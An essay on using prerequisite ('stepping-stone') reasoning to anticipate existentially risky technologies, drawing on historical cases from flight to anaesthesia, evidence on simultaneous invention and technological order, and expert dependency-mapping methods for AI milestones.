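# Using stepping-stone reasoning to anticipate existentially risky technologies

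## What is stepping-stone reasoning, and why use it for existential risks?

Stepping-stone reasoning means inferring what people may build later from what earlier technologies make possible. It matters most to researchers who study existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential), because many of the technologies that worry them do not exist yet. People have applied it to nuclear weapons, molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), computer emulation of human brains, artificial intelligence and mirror bacteria (microbes made from mirror images of life's usual molecules).

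A harmless example makes the idea easier to see. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg, a 26-year-old Swedish scientist, designed a flying machine. Monash University's *Emanuel Swedenborg (1688-1772)* describes an oval sailcloth wing, 32 feet by 24, with a basket for the pilot in the middle and small flapping wings that a coiled spring made easier to work. Swedenborg did not expect it to fly because, he wrote, flight needed more force and less weight than a human body has. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, treats this as an early example of someone foreseeing that one technology would depend on another: a machine heavier than air would need a motor with enough force for its weight. "Motor" is a slightly generous reading, since the best source of power Swedenborg could suggest was a strong spring, but he was right about the requirement. About a century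 later, George Cayley's *On Aerial Navigation* treated the same problem quantitatively and discussed a one-horsepower engine that need weigh no more than 50 pounds. Its developers had abandoned it because its fuel cost far more than a steam engine's. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, 189 years after Swedenborg's design.

The endpoint is the later technology that a forecast is about. In Swedenborg's case, it is a powered, heavier-than-air machine that carries a person. A stepping stone, or step, is any technology, discovery or ability that makes a later one possible or easier. A route is a set of steps that together suffice to reach the endpoint. A prerequisite is a step without which a given route fails, and a bottleneck is a prerequisite that every known route shares. Propeller planes, jets and helicopters follow different routes to flight, but they all need a power source that is strong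 for its weight, so such a power source was a bottleneck for Swedenborg's endpoint.

An engine was not a bottleneck for getting a person off the ground, since the Montgolfier balloon did that in 1783 with hot air. A small change in how a forecaster describes the endpoint can therefore make a bottleneck disappear. This matters a lot when the worry is any weapon that could kill everyone, but the forecast covers only one particular weapon.

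### Forward, backward and negative inference

People use at least three different inferences under this heading, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

A forecaster who reasons forward starts with a new technology and works out what it makes possible. Done well, this shows that something has become feasible, but not that anyone will take it up. The German post office demonstrated working videophones in 1938, and AT&T put commercial ones in New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair. The service peaked at about 500 paying subscribers, according to The Technium, a blog about technology. AT&T dropped it after ten years. Similarly, paper lanterns apparently flew on hot air before 200 AD, but more than 1,500 years passed before a balloon carried a person.

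Forward reasoning also misses things. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar, and was told in the Soviet Union that the work had no significant military value. Sandberg recounts that the military censors, whose job was to spot military uses, let Ufimtsev publish it openly, and that American engineers translated the book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

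Backward reasoning starts from the endpoint and works out what it would require. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls the detailed version "exploratory engineering", which means devising plausible engineering pathways to a technology that nobody can build yet. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses Eric Drexler's term "theoretical applied science" for studying possible physical systems through simulation and derivation from established laws. Bostrom thinks this is arguably the best method for deciding whether an imagined technology is feasible, though it will not always give a clear answer.

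Brain emulation, for example, requires three technologies according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a model, and hardware powerful enough to run the model. An observer can use a list like this to decide what to watch, but it can contain errors that are hard to spot. The guide mentions an objection from the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to go down to the level of molecules and is therefore infeasible. People can agree on the three requirements and still disagree completely about how far away brain emulation is. Listing the steps along one route also doesn't show that anyone will take it. The guide names four other routes to superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain), including ordinary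 AI and brain-computer interfaces.

The negative inference is that an endpoint is not close if a prerequisite for it is missing. Swedenborg's older colleague, the inventor Christopher Polhem, drew this inference at once. In a letter reproduced in Tafel's *Documents Concerning the Life and Character of Emanuel Swedenborg*, Polhem pointed out that birds' feathers, sinews and bones have a lightness and strength found in no other creature, and that builders had no such materials for a machine that had to carry a person. He allowed that if a man could move and direct so large a machine, "the whole thing would be done". His inference was sound, and it held for nearly two centuries. But according to the biography *The Swedenborg epic*, Polhem also ranked artificial flight with perpetual motion and gold-making, which implies that it was impossible. Swedenborg replied by quoting the French writer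 Fontenelle, who said that the art of flying was hardly yet born and that something had to be left for later ages. Polhem's evidence about materials supported the conclusion that flight was not close, but not the claim that it was impossible.

Even the conclusion that a technology is not yet possible is justified only if the missing prerequisite is a bottleneck, meaning that every route to the technology requires it. The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that pessimists habitually consider only one way of building something, find the step that fails, and stop there. A critic of the Montgolfiers or the Wrights could have said correctly that their methods would never reproduce bird flight, but would have been wrong to conclude that human flight was centuries off.

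According to the essay, a missing step can block a technology in two cases. In the first, a physical law rules out the goal itself. In the second, the step has no real alternatives. The essay's example of the second is iterated embryo selection, a proposal to select embryos over many "generations" in the laboratory by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Probably only one procedure for that conversion is workable, so if it fails, the whole scheme fails. Writing a complete genome from scratch, by contrast, can draw on many competing methods of joining DNA.

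This correction is fair but easy to overdo. A technology needs only one route to work, which is a reason to look for other routes but not evidence that they exist. Routes that look separate may also share a hidden prerequisite and fail together. And identifying a true bottleneck doesn't give the forecaster a date, because they still have to estimate how long the missing step will take.

### How one technology bears on another

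Sandberg distinguishes several ways technologies can be related. Only one of them, dependence, makes one technology a strict prerequisite for another. Telescopes need clear glass and the telegraph needs electricity, so clear glass and electricity had to come first.

A technology can also modify what another one does. Radio made telephones mobile, and computers made electrical devices programmable. This matters especially when forecasting dangers, because two technologies that are tolerable separately may be much less so together. Sandberg worries that AI-supported genomics and automated laboratories could make dangerous biology far more accessible to people willing to use it unsafely.

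A technology depends less on any one component when others can do the same job. A computer needs switches, for example, but they can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. Anyone who put "vacuum tube" on the map instead of "switch" would have expected computers to stop shrinking when vacuum tubes did.

A technology can also influence later ones through society. The first to arrive tends to attract investment, leaving less for its rivals. It shapes norms, because the public's reaction to it affects how people receive later technologies. It may also gain many users and set a standard that latecomers struggle to displace, and regulators may write their rules around it. These social effects seldom determine whether a later technology is possible, but they can greatly change when it arrives. They will not appear on a diagram that shows only which technologies depend on which.

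Bostrom uses a separate term, technology coupling, for cases where developing one technology tends to lead soon to another. Brain emulation is again the standard example. Neuromorphic AI borrows from the brain's design without copying any individual brain, and it does not depend on emulation. But work on scanning and modelling brains would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI, and might do so before anyone had completed a faithful emulation. A funder who wanted emulation and feared neuromorphic AI therefore could not easily fund emulation alone.

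### Why existential risks call for it

Most dangers are better estimated by counting past cases, as insurers do when they use accident records to price car insurance. No such record can exist for human extinction, because nobody would survive to write it. The absence of past cases is therefore weak reassurance in general, and it offers none about a technology that has never existed. Urbanomic's *Future Trajectories*, an excerpt from the book *X-Risk*, recalls Aristotle's belief that people had already made nearly every discovery, and had made it infinitely often. If he were right, humanity would also have met every danger before, and experience would be a sufficient guide.

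Learning by trial and error fails for a similar reason. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2002 warning about destructive nanobots that can copy themselves in the wild: "even a single breach could be terminal".

Timing also matters. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes its best-known form: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out Collingridge's example, the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design cheaply, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious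 and the car is very hard to change, partly because other technologies have come to depend on it and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses another reason, which is that groups with an interest in the technology's survival have grown up around it.

Collingridge's remedy was to give up on prediction and prefer technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. Croy objects that this still requires prediction. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, and so could not have known which design would be easier to correct. Existential risks pose a simpler problem for the remedy, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

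Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because so much was already known about similar technologies. Stepping-stone reasoning assumes that this kind of knowledge can make a new technology's effects partly predictable. The assumption may even be slightly safer for the worst technologies than for cars, because smog was an indirect effect of millions of people driving, whereas the destructiveness of a nuclear weapon follows directly from the energy that nuclear reactions release. More generally, Sandberg points out that risks tend to be easier to anticipate when they are tied to a technology's defining feature.

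Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that preparing for the future requires resilient institutions and a capacity to learn from experience rather than accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that learning from experience is useless unless we can predict that its lessons will still apply. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether predictions about unbuilt technologies are any good, only that some prediction is unavoidable.

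### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If true, this would partly settle which capabilities forecasters should expect. The argument is that neglecting a capability only delays it. If nobody funds the direct route, an indirect one may turn up, or general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg adds that when any single actor can develop a technology, and the actors judge its merits independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead by mistake approaches certainty as their number grows.

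Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a capability that they could have developed, even though other research continues.

The restriction to "important basic" capabilities matters. Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of their parts, so even some fairly simple machines will never exist. This is not a problem for Bostrom's version, which concerns broad capabilities rather than individual devices. It is more of a problem for looser restatements such as the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, which extends the claim to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow.

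The most likely counterexamples to the conjecture are bans. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and Sandberg judges that interest in them remains low. Nielsen thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, despite their commercial potential, by making them expensive to develop. But Sandberg finds that no ban in his survey was watertight, and that bans work least well against technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and widely wanted. None of this evidence can settle whether the conjecture is true, because it has no deadline and so is compatible with a ban that lasts thirty years, or even three hundred. The lack of a deadline protects the conjecture from refutation but also makes it much less useful.

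The conjecture is about whether technologies eventually arrive, but a forecaster also needs to know in what order and when. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to a journey: it may be very hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before the helicopter. Charles Babbage was planning mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and nobody built a full-size working one to his designs until 1991, even though workshops of his time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. Both cases fit the conjecture, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict when the machines would be built.

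The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long-range sea voyages, and the New World escaped its great epidemics. In another, space rocketry came before nuclear weapons, and people might have settled beyond Earth before they were able to wreck it. These histories end with the same technologies as ours but very different numbers of people alive. How much the order of inventions could have varied is a historical question.

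Current arguments about AI are also about timing. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 by slowing research, so that the world is ready for it. Someone who fully accepts the completion conjecture could support or oppose this proposal, because the disagreement is only about when superintelligence arrives.

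## Do technologies arrive in a fixed order?

Anyone who forecasts from stepping stones assumes that technologies arrive in some kind of order. The weaker version of this assumption is that a technology cannot arrive before its prerequisites, which is true more or less by definition. The stronger version is that technologies follow a single sequence, so that if history ran again, people would invent much the same things in much the same order. If the stronger version were true, forecasters could predict which technology comes next, and perhaps roughly when. There is evidence of order, but most of it supports the weaker version.

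### Heilbroner's case for one sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic statement of the stronger version in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technology develops along "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his account, a society has to pass through the age of the hand mill before the age of the steam mill, master steam before it can move on to hydroelectric plants, and live with electricity before it can have nuclear power. Heilbroner limited the claim to technologies of production and to societies that want to develop them. He admitted that he knew of no empirical studies of the question.

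He offered three observations in support. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a shared frontier of knowledge. Technology also seldom leaps ahead. Nobody in 1700 was trying to extract power from the atom, for example. Finally, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or 50 years. This last observation is weak, because scientists may be willing to make predictions that turn out to be wrong.

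Heilbroner's explanation for the sequence is more persuasive than his evidence for it. He argues that people in any age can build only what their knowledge and manufacturing ability allow. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which requires specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

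These constraints rule out some paths but leave more than one open. A hydroelectric plant needs a water turbine and a generator, neither of which contains a steam engine. Steam came first, and the metalworking that grew up around it surely helped, but that makes steam a step on the route people happened to take, not a bottleneck. Heilbroner himself warned that arguments about technical sequences easily mistake "after" for "because of".

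### How common is simultaneous invention?

Simultaneous invention is the most famous evidence for a fixed order. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that several people apparently made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961, and noticed that people had been rediscovering the phenomenon itself since the early nineteenth century. In one of the most striking cases, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on 14 February 1876, a few hours apart.

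Some of the other cases on Ogburn and Thomas's list were not really simultaneous. The list includes Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, which he reported in 1865 and three other scientists rediscovered in 1900. A list of simultaneous inventions also cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looks for better estimates of the share of discoveries that more than one person or team makes independently. He starts with a 1966 survey of scientists, in which 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in one database before publication, and 2.9 percent of the proteins in it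 involved more than one team. Patents give a far lower figure. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to 0.02 percent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period.

Clancy then works out how long the world might have to wait for an idea if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is a constant 2 to 3 percent a year, the probability that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20), so most such ideas would still be unpublished by then.

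Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) reaches a very different figure. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He counted a rival only if the idea could plausibly have worked, and he tried to exclude copies. For 105 inventions (55 percent), somebody else had at least described a workable mechanism or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38 percent), somebody else had succeeded or come close. The rate did not change much over time or between kinds of invention.

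The two estimates are compatible because Potter's sample contains only inventions that proved very important, and important problems attract more people. In the protein data that Clancy reports, the most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the chance of rediscovery is 10 percent a year instead of 2 or 3, the probability of a 20-year wait falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in central areas of knowledge but not in minor ones. The discoveries most likely to be long delayed are those whose importance nobody sees until afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

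Potter's count still corrects some of the bolder claims. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys in which two or more teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. In Potter's sample, well under half were invented this way, although some duplicates have probably left no trace. His figure also depends on many judgement calls about who knew of whose work.

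For existential risks, the practical lesson is that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention that many people already want. The race between Bell and Gray is much weaker evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order, because both men lived in the same country at the same time and could draw on the same science. It shows that either man was replaceable given what people knew in 1876, but it doesn't show that people had to know those things by then or learn them in the order they did.

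In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) argues that people who cite lists of multiple inventions are asking the wrong question, because asking whether we would have had the light bulb without Edison takes the knowledge of electricity for granted. He would rather ask whether other civilisations would eventually have developed the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and he thinks the answer is basically no. He adds that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. This is hard to reconcile with the technological completion conjecture, but it is a guess about a history that neither he nor his opponents can observe. His criticism of the lists holds even if the guess is wrong.

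Researchers who cannot communicate provide a fairer test. *What Technology Wants*, a 2010 book by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes such a case from the Second World War. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, cut off from one another by war or secrecy, all found the "four-factor formula", which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. This is good evidence that the formula was an obvious next step for anyone who already knew about fission. But only two of the teams built it into their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory, which suggests that groups that take the same step may not all take the next one.

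Longer separations produced more divergence, and a few years of isolation were enough to change what scientists worked on. The First World War cut scientists off from enemy countries' journals and conferences, and Clancy describes a study that compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before 1914, American papers resembled those from the Central Powers about as much as they resembled one another. The similarity between the two sides then fell each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had hardly touched. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. These cases concern research topics rather than machines, and both sides may well have found the great results.

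### Did separate continents follow the same sequence?

Prehistory is the nearest thing to several runs of history, because people on different continents had little or no contact. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) uses a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared separately in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia). Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four. With a librarian, Michelle McGinnis, he also listed 83 later inventions that appeared on more than one continent, such as the loom, the sundial and the vault, and again found a similar order.

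Some technologies arrive in a fixed order because one requires the other, as textiles require thread. But according to Kelly, pottery also always came before metalwork, and rock art before sewing, although in each case the later technology doesn't obviously require the earlier one. Kelly concludes that technology develops along a universal path.

This evidence has several problems. The catalogue includes only innovations that turned up in at least three regions, so an innovation that a region skipped cannot lower the correlation much. For example, people in the ancient Americas made toys with wheels but apparently never used the wheel for carts or pottery. The regions also may not be independent, because the people who walked into the Americas from Asia presumably brought fire, blades and sewing with them. Finally, archaeologists can date most of these innovations only loosely.

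A high correlation is also much weaker evidence of a single path than it looks. Suppose 54 inventions form three chains of 18. Each invention requires the one before it in its chain, but the chains are independent, so a history can interleave them in any way. That allows about 9 × 10^23 orders, yet the expected correlation between the inventions' ranks in two randomly chosen orders is about 0.93. With six independent chains of nine, it is still 0.83.

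If Kelly's coefficient is an ordinary rank correlation, his figures are about what we would see if the inventions came from a few separate crafts, with a fixed order within each craft but not between crafts. Mathematicians would call this a partial order, because some pairs of inventions must come in a certain order and the rest can come in either order. Prerequisites alone are enough to create a partial order.

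### Technologies as combinations of earlier ones

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur explains such chains by arguing that technologies are combinations of earlier technologies, which are themselves combinations. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Once a combination works, it can become a component of something else, so the supply of building blocks grows. A complicated device cannot be built until enough of its parts exist. Every technology ultimately exploits some natural phenomenon, such as the expansion of heated gas. The discovery of new phenomena, like X-rays in 1895, adds building blocks that nobody could have predicted by rearranging the old ones.

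Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested the idea with a simulation in their 2006 paper, *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. Their program started with a NAND gate, a simple logic circuit, and a list of useful functions, from basic logical operations to adding binary numbers. At each step it wired a few existing circuits together at random. If the result performed one of the listed functions better than any earlier circuit, the program kept it and could use it as a component in later circuits.

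The program eventually built circuits that add two eight-bit numbers. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with such a circuit's 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so a blind search would have had no realistic chance of finding the right one. The program found it because it had already found simpler circuits that were useful in their own right. Arthur and Polak report that complicated circuits arose only in this way. They compare their result with an earlier experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues, in which self-copying computer programs evolved a complex function only when simpler ones also brought a reward.

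The simulation clearly shows that a complex technology can require useful intermediate steps, but it gives only limited support to the strong claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Every run began with the same component and the same list of needs, yet the order varied. A circuit for negation usually appeared before one for implication ("if A, then B"), but occasionally it appeared after. Arthur and Polak also wrote the list of needs themselves, which ensured that intermediate steps were rewarded. Real inventors have no guarantee of such rewards, and the steps that matter may look nothing like the final technology.

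The same account can also support the opposite conclusion. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and larger groups soon become too numerous to search. If people have tried only a small and haphazard part of what is possible, the technologies they ended up with may depend a lot on where they started. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes this argument seriously but thinks it has limits. Few of the possible combinations may be useful, there may be many ways to discover the same regularities of nature, and human inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He suspects that the major kinds of technology would tend to appear in any history, but that their timing, order and details could vary a great deal. This would be awkward for forecasters, because the eventual list of technologies would be more predictable than the order in which they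 arrive.

### Does progress in one field predict progress in another?

If technologies are made of earlier ones, a burst of invention in one field should lead to more invention in the fields that build on it. Patents allow a direct test, because each patent cites the earlier ones it draws on.

In *Innovation network* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr used 1.8 million US patents to predict how much patenting there would be in each class of technology after 1995. They used citations made between 1975 and 1994 to measure how strongly each class drew on every other class. They then combined that network with the recent growth of patenting in each class's "upstream" classes, the ones it tends to cite. The predictions did well, and classes whose upstream classes had seen a lot of patenting went on to produce more patents themselves.

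Anton Pichler, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer covered a longer period in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020), using US patents from 1836 to 2017. In their model, a field's rate of innovation depends partly on the rates in the fields it relies on. They tested it on years they had not used to fit it, and compared it with models based only on a field's own past. Including the other fields improved predictability by 20 percent on average, and by 28 percent when they gave the model those fields' actual future rates.

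Both studies are good evidence that dependence between technologies is strong enough to be useful in forecasting. But they predict how fast patenting will grow within known fields, and a field must have patents before anyone can estimate what it cites or how quickly it is growing. Neither study tests whether the network could have been used to predict a field that had not begun, which is what someone worried about an unbuilt weapon needs. A forecaster could reasonably use these studies to judge whether the missing steps towards an endpoint are likely to speed up, provided those steps lie in established fields.

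### Inventions that came late

A forecaster can see only an invention's prerequisites, which would matter less if inventions always followed as soon as their prerequisites were in place. Often they do follow fairly soon. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports another of Potter's projects, in which he used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. He found that most could not have come much earlier. The light, powerful engine that Swedenborg lacked existed from about 1880, so an aeroplane became feasible in the late 1880s, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew.

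Marginal Revolution presents this as reassuring and describes the Wrights as only just behind the earliest feasible date. That is fair on the scale of human history, but 15 years is a long time for anyone deciding when to prepare for a dangerous technology. The method also probably understates the gaps. Someone looking back at an invention knows which prerequisites the inventor used, and may overlook a cruder version that would have worked without them. And the sample omits technologies that people could have built long ago but still haven't thought of.

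Some gaps were very long, like the one between the paper lantern and the hot-air balloon. Wheeled luggage dates from the 1970s, although people had used wheels and luggage for thousands of years. Potter's project classes the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, as quite far behind.

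Anaesthesia is the most instructive of these examples. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons did not use either widely until the 1840s. Then several people took up ether almost at once. Ogburn and Thomas list Crawford Long in 1842 and four others in 1846. The invention was therefore simultaneous but also very late. A cluster of inventors shows that something had recently changed, but the change might have been in people's attitudes or in what they happened to have heard about, rather than the arrival of a missing prerequisite.

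Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, points out that an invention also needs a market, even if it is technically possible. Wheels on a suitcase are of little use when a porter carries it or the road is mud. The lack of carts in the Americas is less puzzling given that most of the people there had no large draught animals. Lack of demand explains only some delays, though, since a wheelbarrow needs no draught animal and people on any building site could have used one.

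Mokyr has a useful way of sorting these cases. He separates three questions that the word "inevitable" runs together:

- whether a society acquires the necessary knowledge of nature
- whether anyone turns that knowledge into a workable technique
- whether people then choose to use the technique

A technology can fail to appear at any of these points. Earlier societies could easily have made wheelbarrows and spectacles, which Europeans took up in the Middle Ages, or barbed wire, which came in the nineteenth century, but according to Mokyr nobody had thought of them. Once people saw these inventions, they adopted them enthusiastically. In other cases, people thought of a technique but couldn't get the materials, or met resistance from guilds, priests or established firms.

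Heilbroner later wrote that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent, because no strong economic pressure guided how people applied it. A modern determinist could therefore discount the lanterns and the toy wheels as evidence. *No True Scotland*, an essay from the blog criticalmaas, objects that nobody has a principled rule for deciding which societies count. Historians disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible, so they cannot say which earlier technologies led towards it and which were dead ends. If a determinist excludes every society that took a different path, no evidence could count against the theory.

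The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that ancient delays are a good guide to modern ones. Far more researchers are working now, they hear of new results within days, and investors pay them to look for applications. It would be surprising if a useful and cheap device now went unnoticed for centuries. Wheeled luggage shows that industrial societies can still overlook things, but it is a minor product, and I would not expect the same neglect of a new weapon or energy source.

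Sandberg argues that when technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, the order in which they arrive is largely accidental. This holds even if delays have become shorter. Suppose one technology could arrive at any time between 20 and 80 years from now, and an unrelated one between 30 and 90, with every year in each range equally likely. The technology with the earlier expected date would still come second about 35 percent of the time. Vaccines and ocean-going ships, from Sandberg's imagined history, could have arrived in either order because neither is a component of the other. Ocean voyages require ships, so they had to come later.

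### Earliest dates and actual dates

Prerequisites are therefore much more useful for estimating the earliest date a technology could arrive than for predicting when it will arrive. If there are several routes to a technology, the earliest possible date is when all the prerequisites for any one of them first exist. Mokyr, who stresses contingency as much as anyone, accepts that his approach can rule out techniques whose basis in knowledge does not yet exist, even though it cannot predict which techniques will appear. If a forecaster overlooks a route, the technology could arrive before the estimated earliest date.

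The time between the earliest possible date and the actual one depends on how many people are looking, what they expect to gain, what it costs to try, and whether anyone has had the idea. Clancy's and Potter's figures suggest that it will usually be shorter for technologies whose importance is obvious in advance. These include many of the technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe, because governments and companies want the power or profit they could bring. For those, it would be unwise to count on a long delay once the last prerequisite is in place. But a forecaster cannot infer a short delay from importance alone. The need for pain relief during surgery was obvious, yet patients waited more than 40 years for it after Davy's suggestion.

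## How are the steps mapped and turned into a forecast?

To estimate the earliest date a technology could arrive, a forecaster needs a list of its prerequisites. If nobody has built the technology yet, that list can only come from judgement. Forecasters usually turn the list into a dependency map, a diagram with arrows showing which steps depend on which. They then assign probabilities or dates to the steps and combine them. Each stage can introduce its own errors, and some of the largest come from arithmetic that looks sound.

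### Finding the steps

In the 1960s, military and space planners used a similar diagram, the relevance tree. It has an objective at the top, such as landing people on the Moon. The levels below list the systems the objective requires, then their components, and finally the unsolved technical problems. In PATTERN, a version that the American company Honeywell developed, experts weighted each branch by how much it contributed to the one above. Multiplying the weights down the tree gave every unsolved problem a score. The scores helped managers decide what to fund, but didn't reflect how likely anyone was to solve the problems.

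Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s as a way of questioning experts. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, because people in ordinary meetings tend to defer to whoever is most senior or talks most. The organisers send back a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the members revise their answers over several rounds. In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. Such agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because members may simply drift towards the middle of the group.

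*Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020), a workshop paper, proposed combining expert judgement with dependency maps to anticipate progress in AI. Cremer and Whittlestone revised the method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They were dissatisfied with surveys that only ask experts when something will happen, because a date doesn't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but that can hardly explain a gap of 69 years.

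In this method, a canary is a milestone that gives early warning because many later steps depend on it. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. The organisers first choose an endpoint and collect milestones from experts in many fields, asking each expert only questions they are qualified to answer. A machine learning researcher has no special knowledge of the whole path to human-level AI but knows where today's methods fail, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then treat overcoming each of these limitations as a milestone.

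Next, the experts meet to draw the arrows. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, though the organisers can choose a stricter meaning, such as that B requires A. The experts work in small groups with mixed expertise, and each group draws its own map. The organisers look for what the maps have in common, and the participants discuss the remaining disagreements and vote on them if necessary. The 2020 paper recommends a diagram called a fuzzy cognitive map. Each milestone has a value between 0 and 1 for how fully it is present, and each arrow can have a weight, so a computer can simulate how progress on one milestone affects others.

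The experts then identify the canaries. In the 2020 version, these are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. The 2021 version also includes bottlenecks, which is an improvement because every route to an endpoint can pass through a step that has only one arrow leaving it.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with election manipulation. An investigator could interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. If they answered that voters stop replying once they notice an account is automated, the accounts' language ability would be a bottleneck. Language experts could then map the milestones towards improving it. Sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinion and emotion in text, might be a canary.

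### A trial with 25 experts

Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of the method on "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, including nine in machine learning, five in other computer science related to AI, and three in philosophy. The rest came from psychology, animal cognition, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. One opening question was what deep learning, the dominant method in AI, would never be able to do. The answers produced 34 milestones, including causal reasoning, common sense, reading comprehension and learning from small amounts of data.

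Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map and its arrows themselves, without a panel. They reasoned, for example, that a system needs flexible memory (knowledge stored in a form it can retrieve and update) to reinterpret old data, to keep learning, and to plan when rewards come long after the actions that earned them. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows were flexible memory and "symbol-like representations", which are abstract descriptions whose parts a system can separate and recombine. The 2021 version added a third candidate, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

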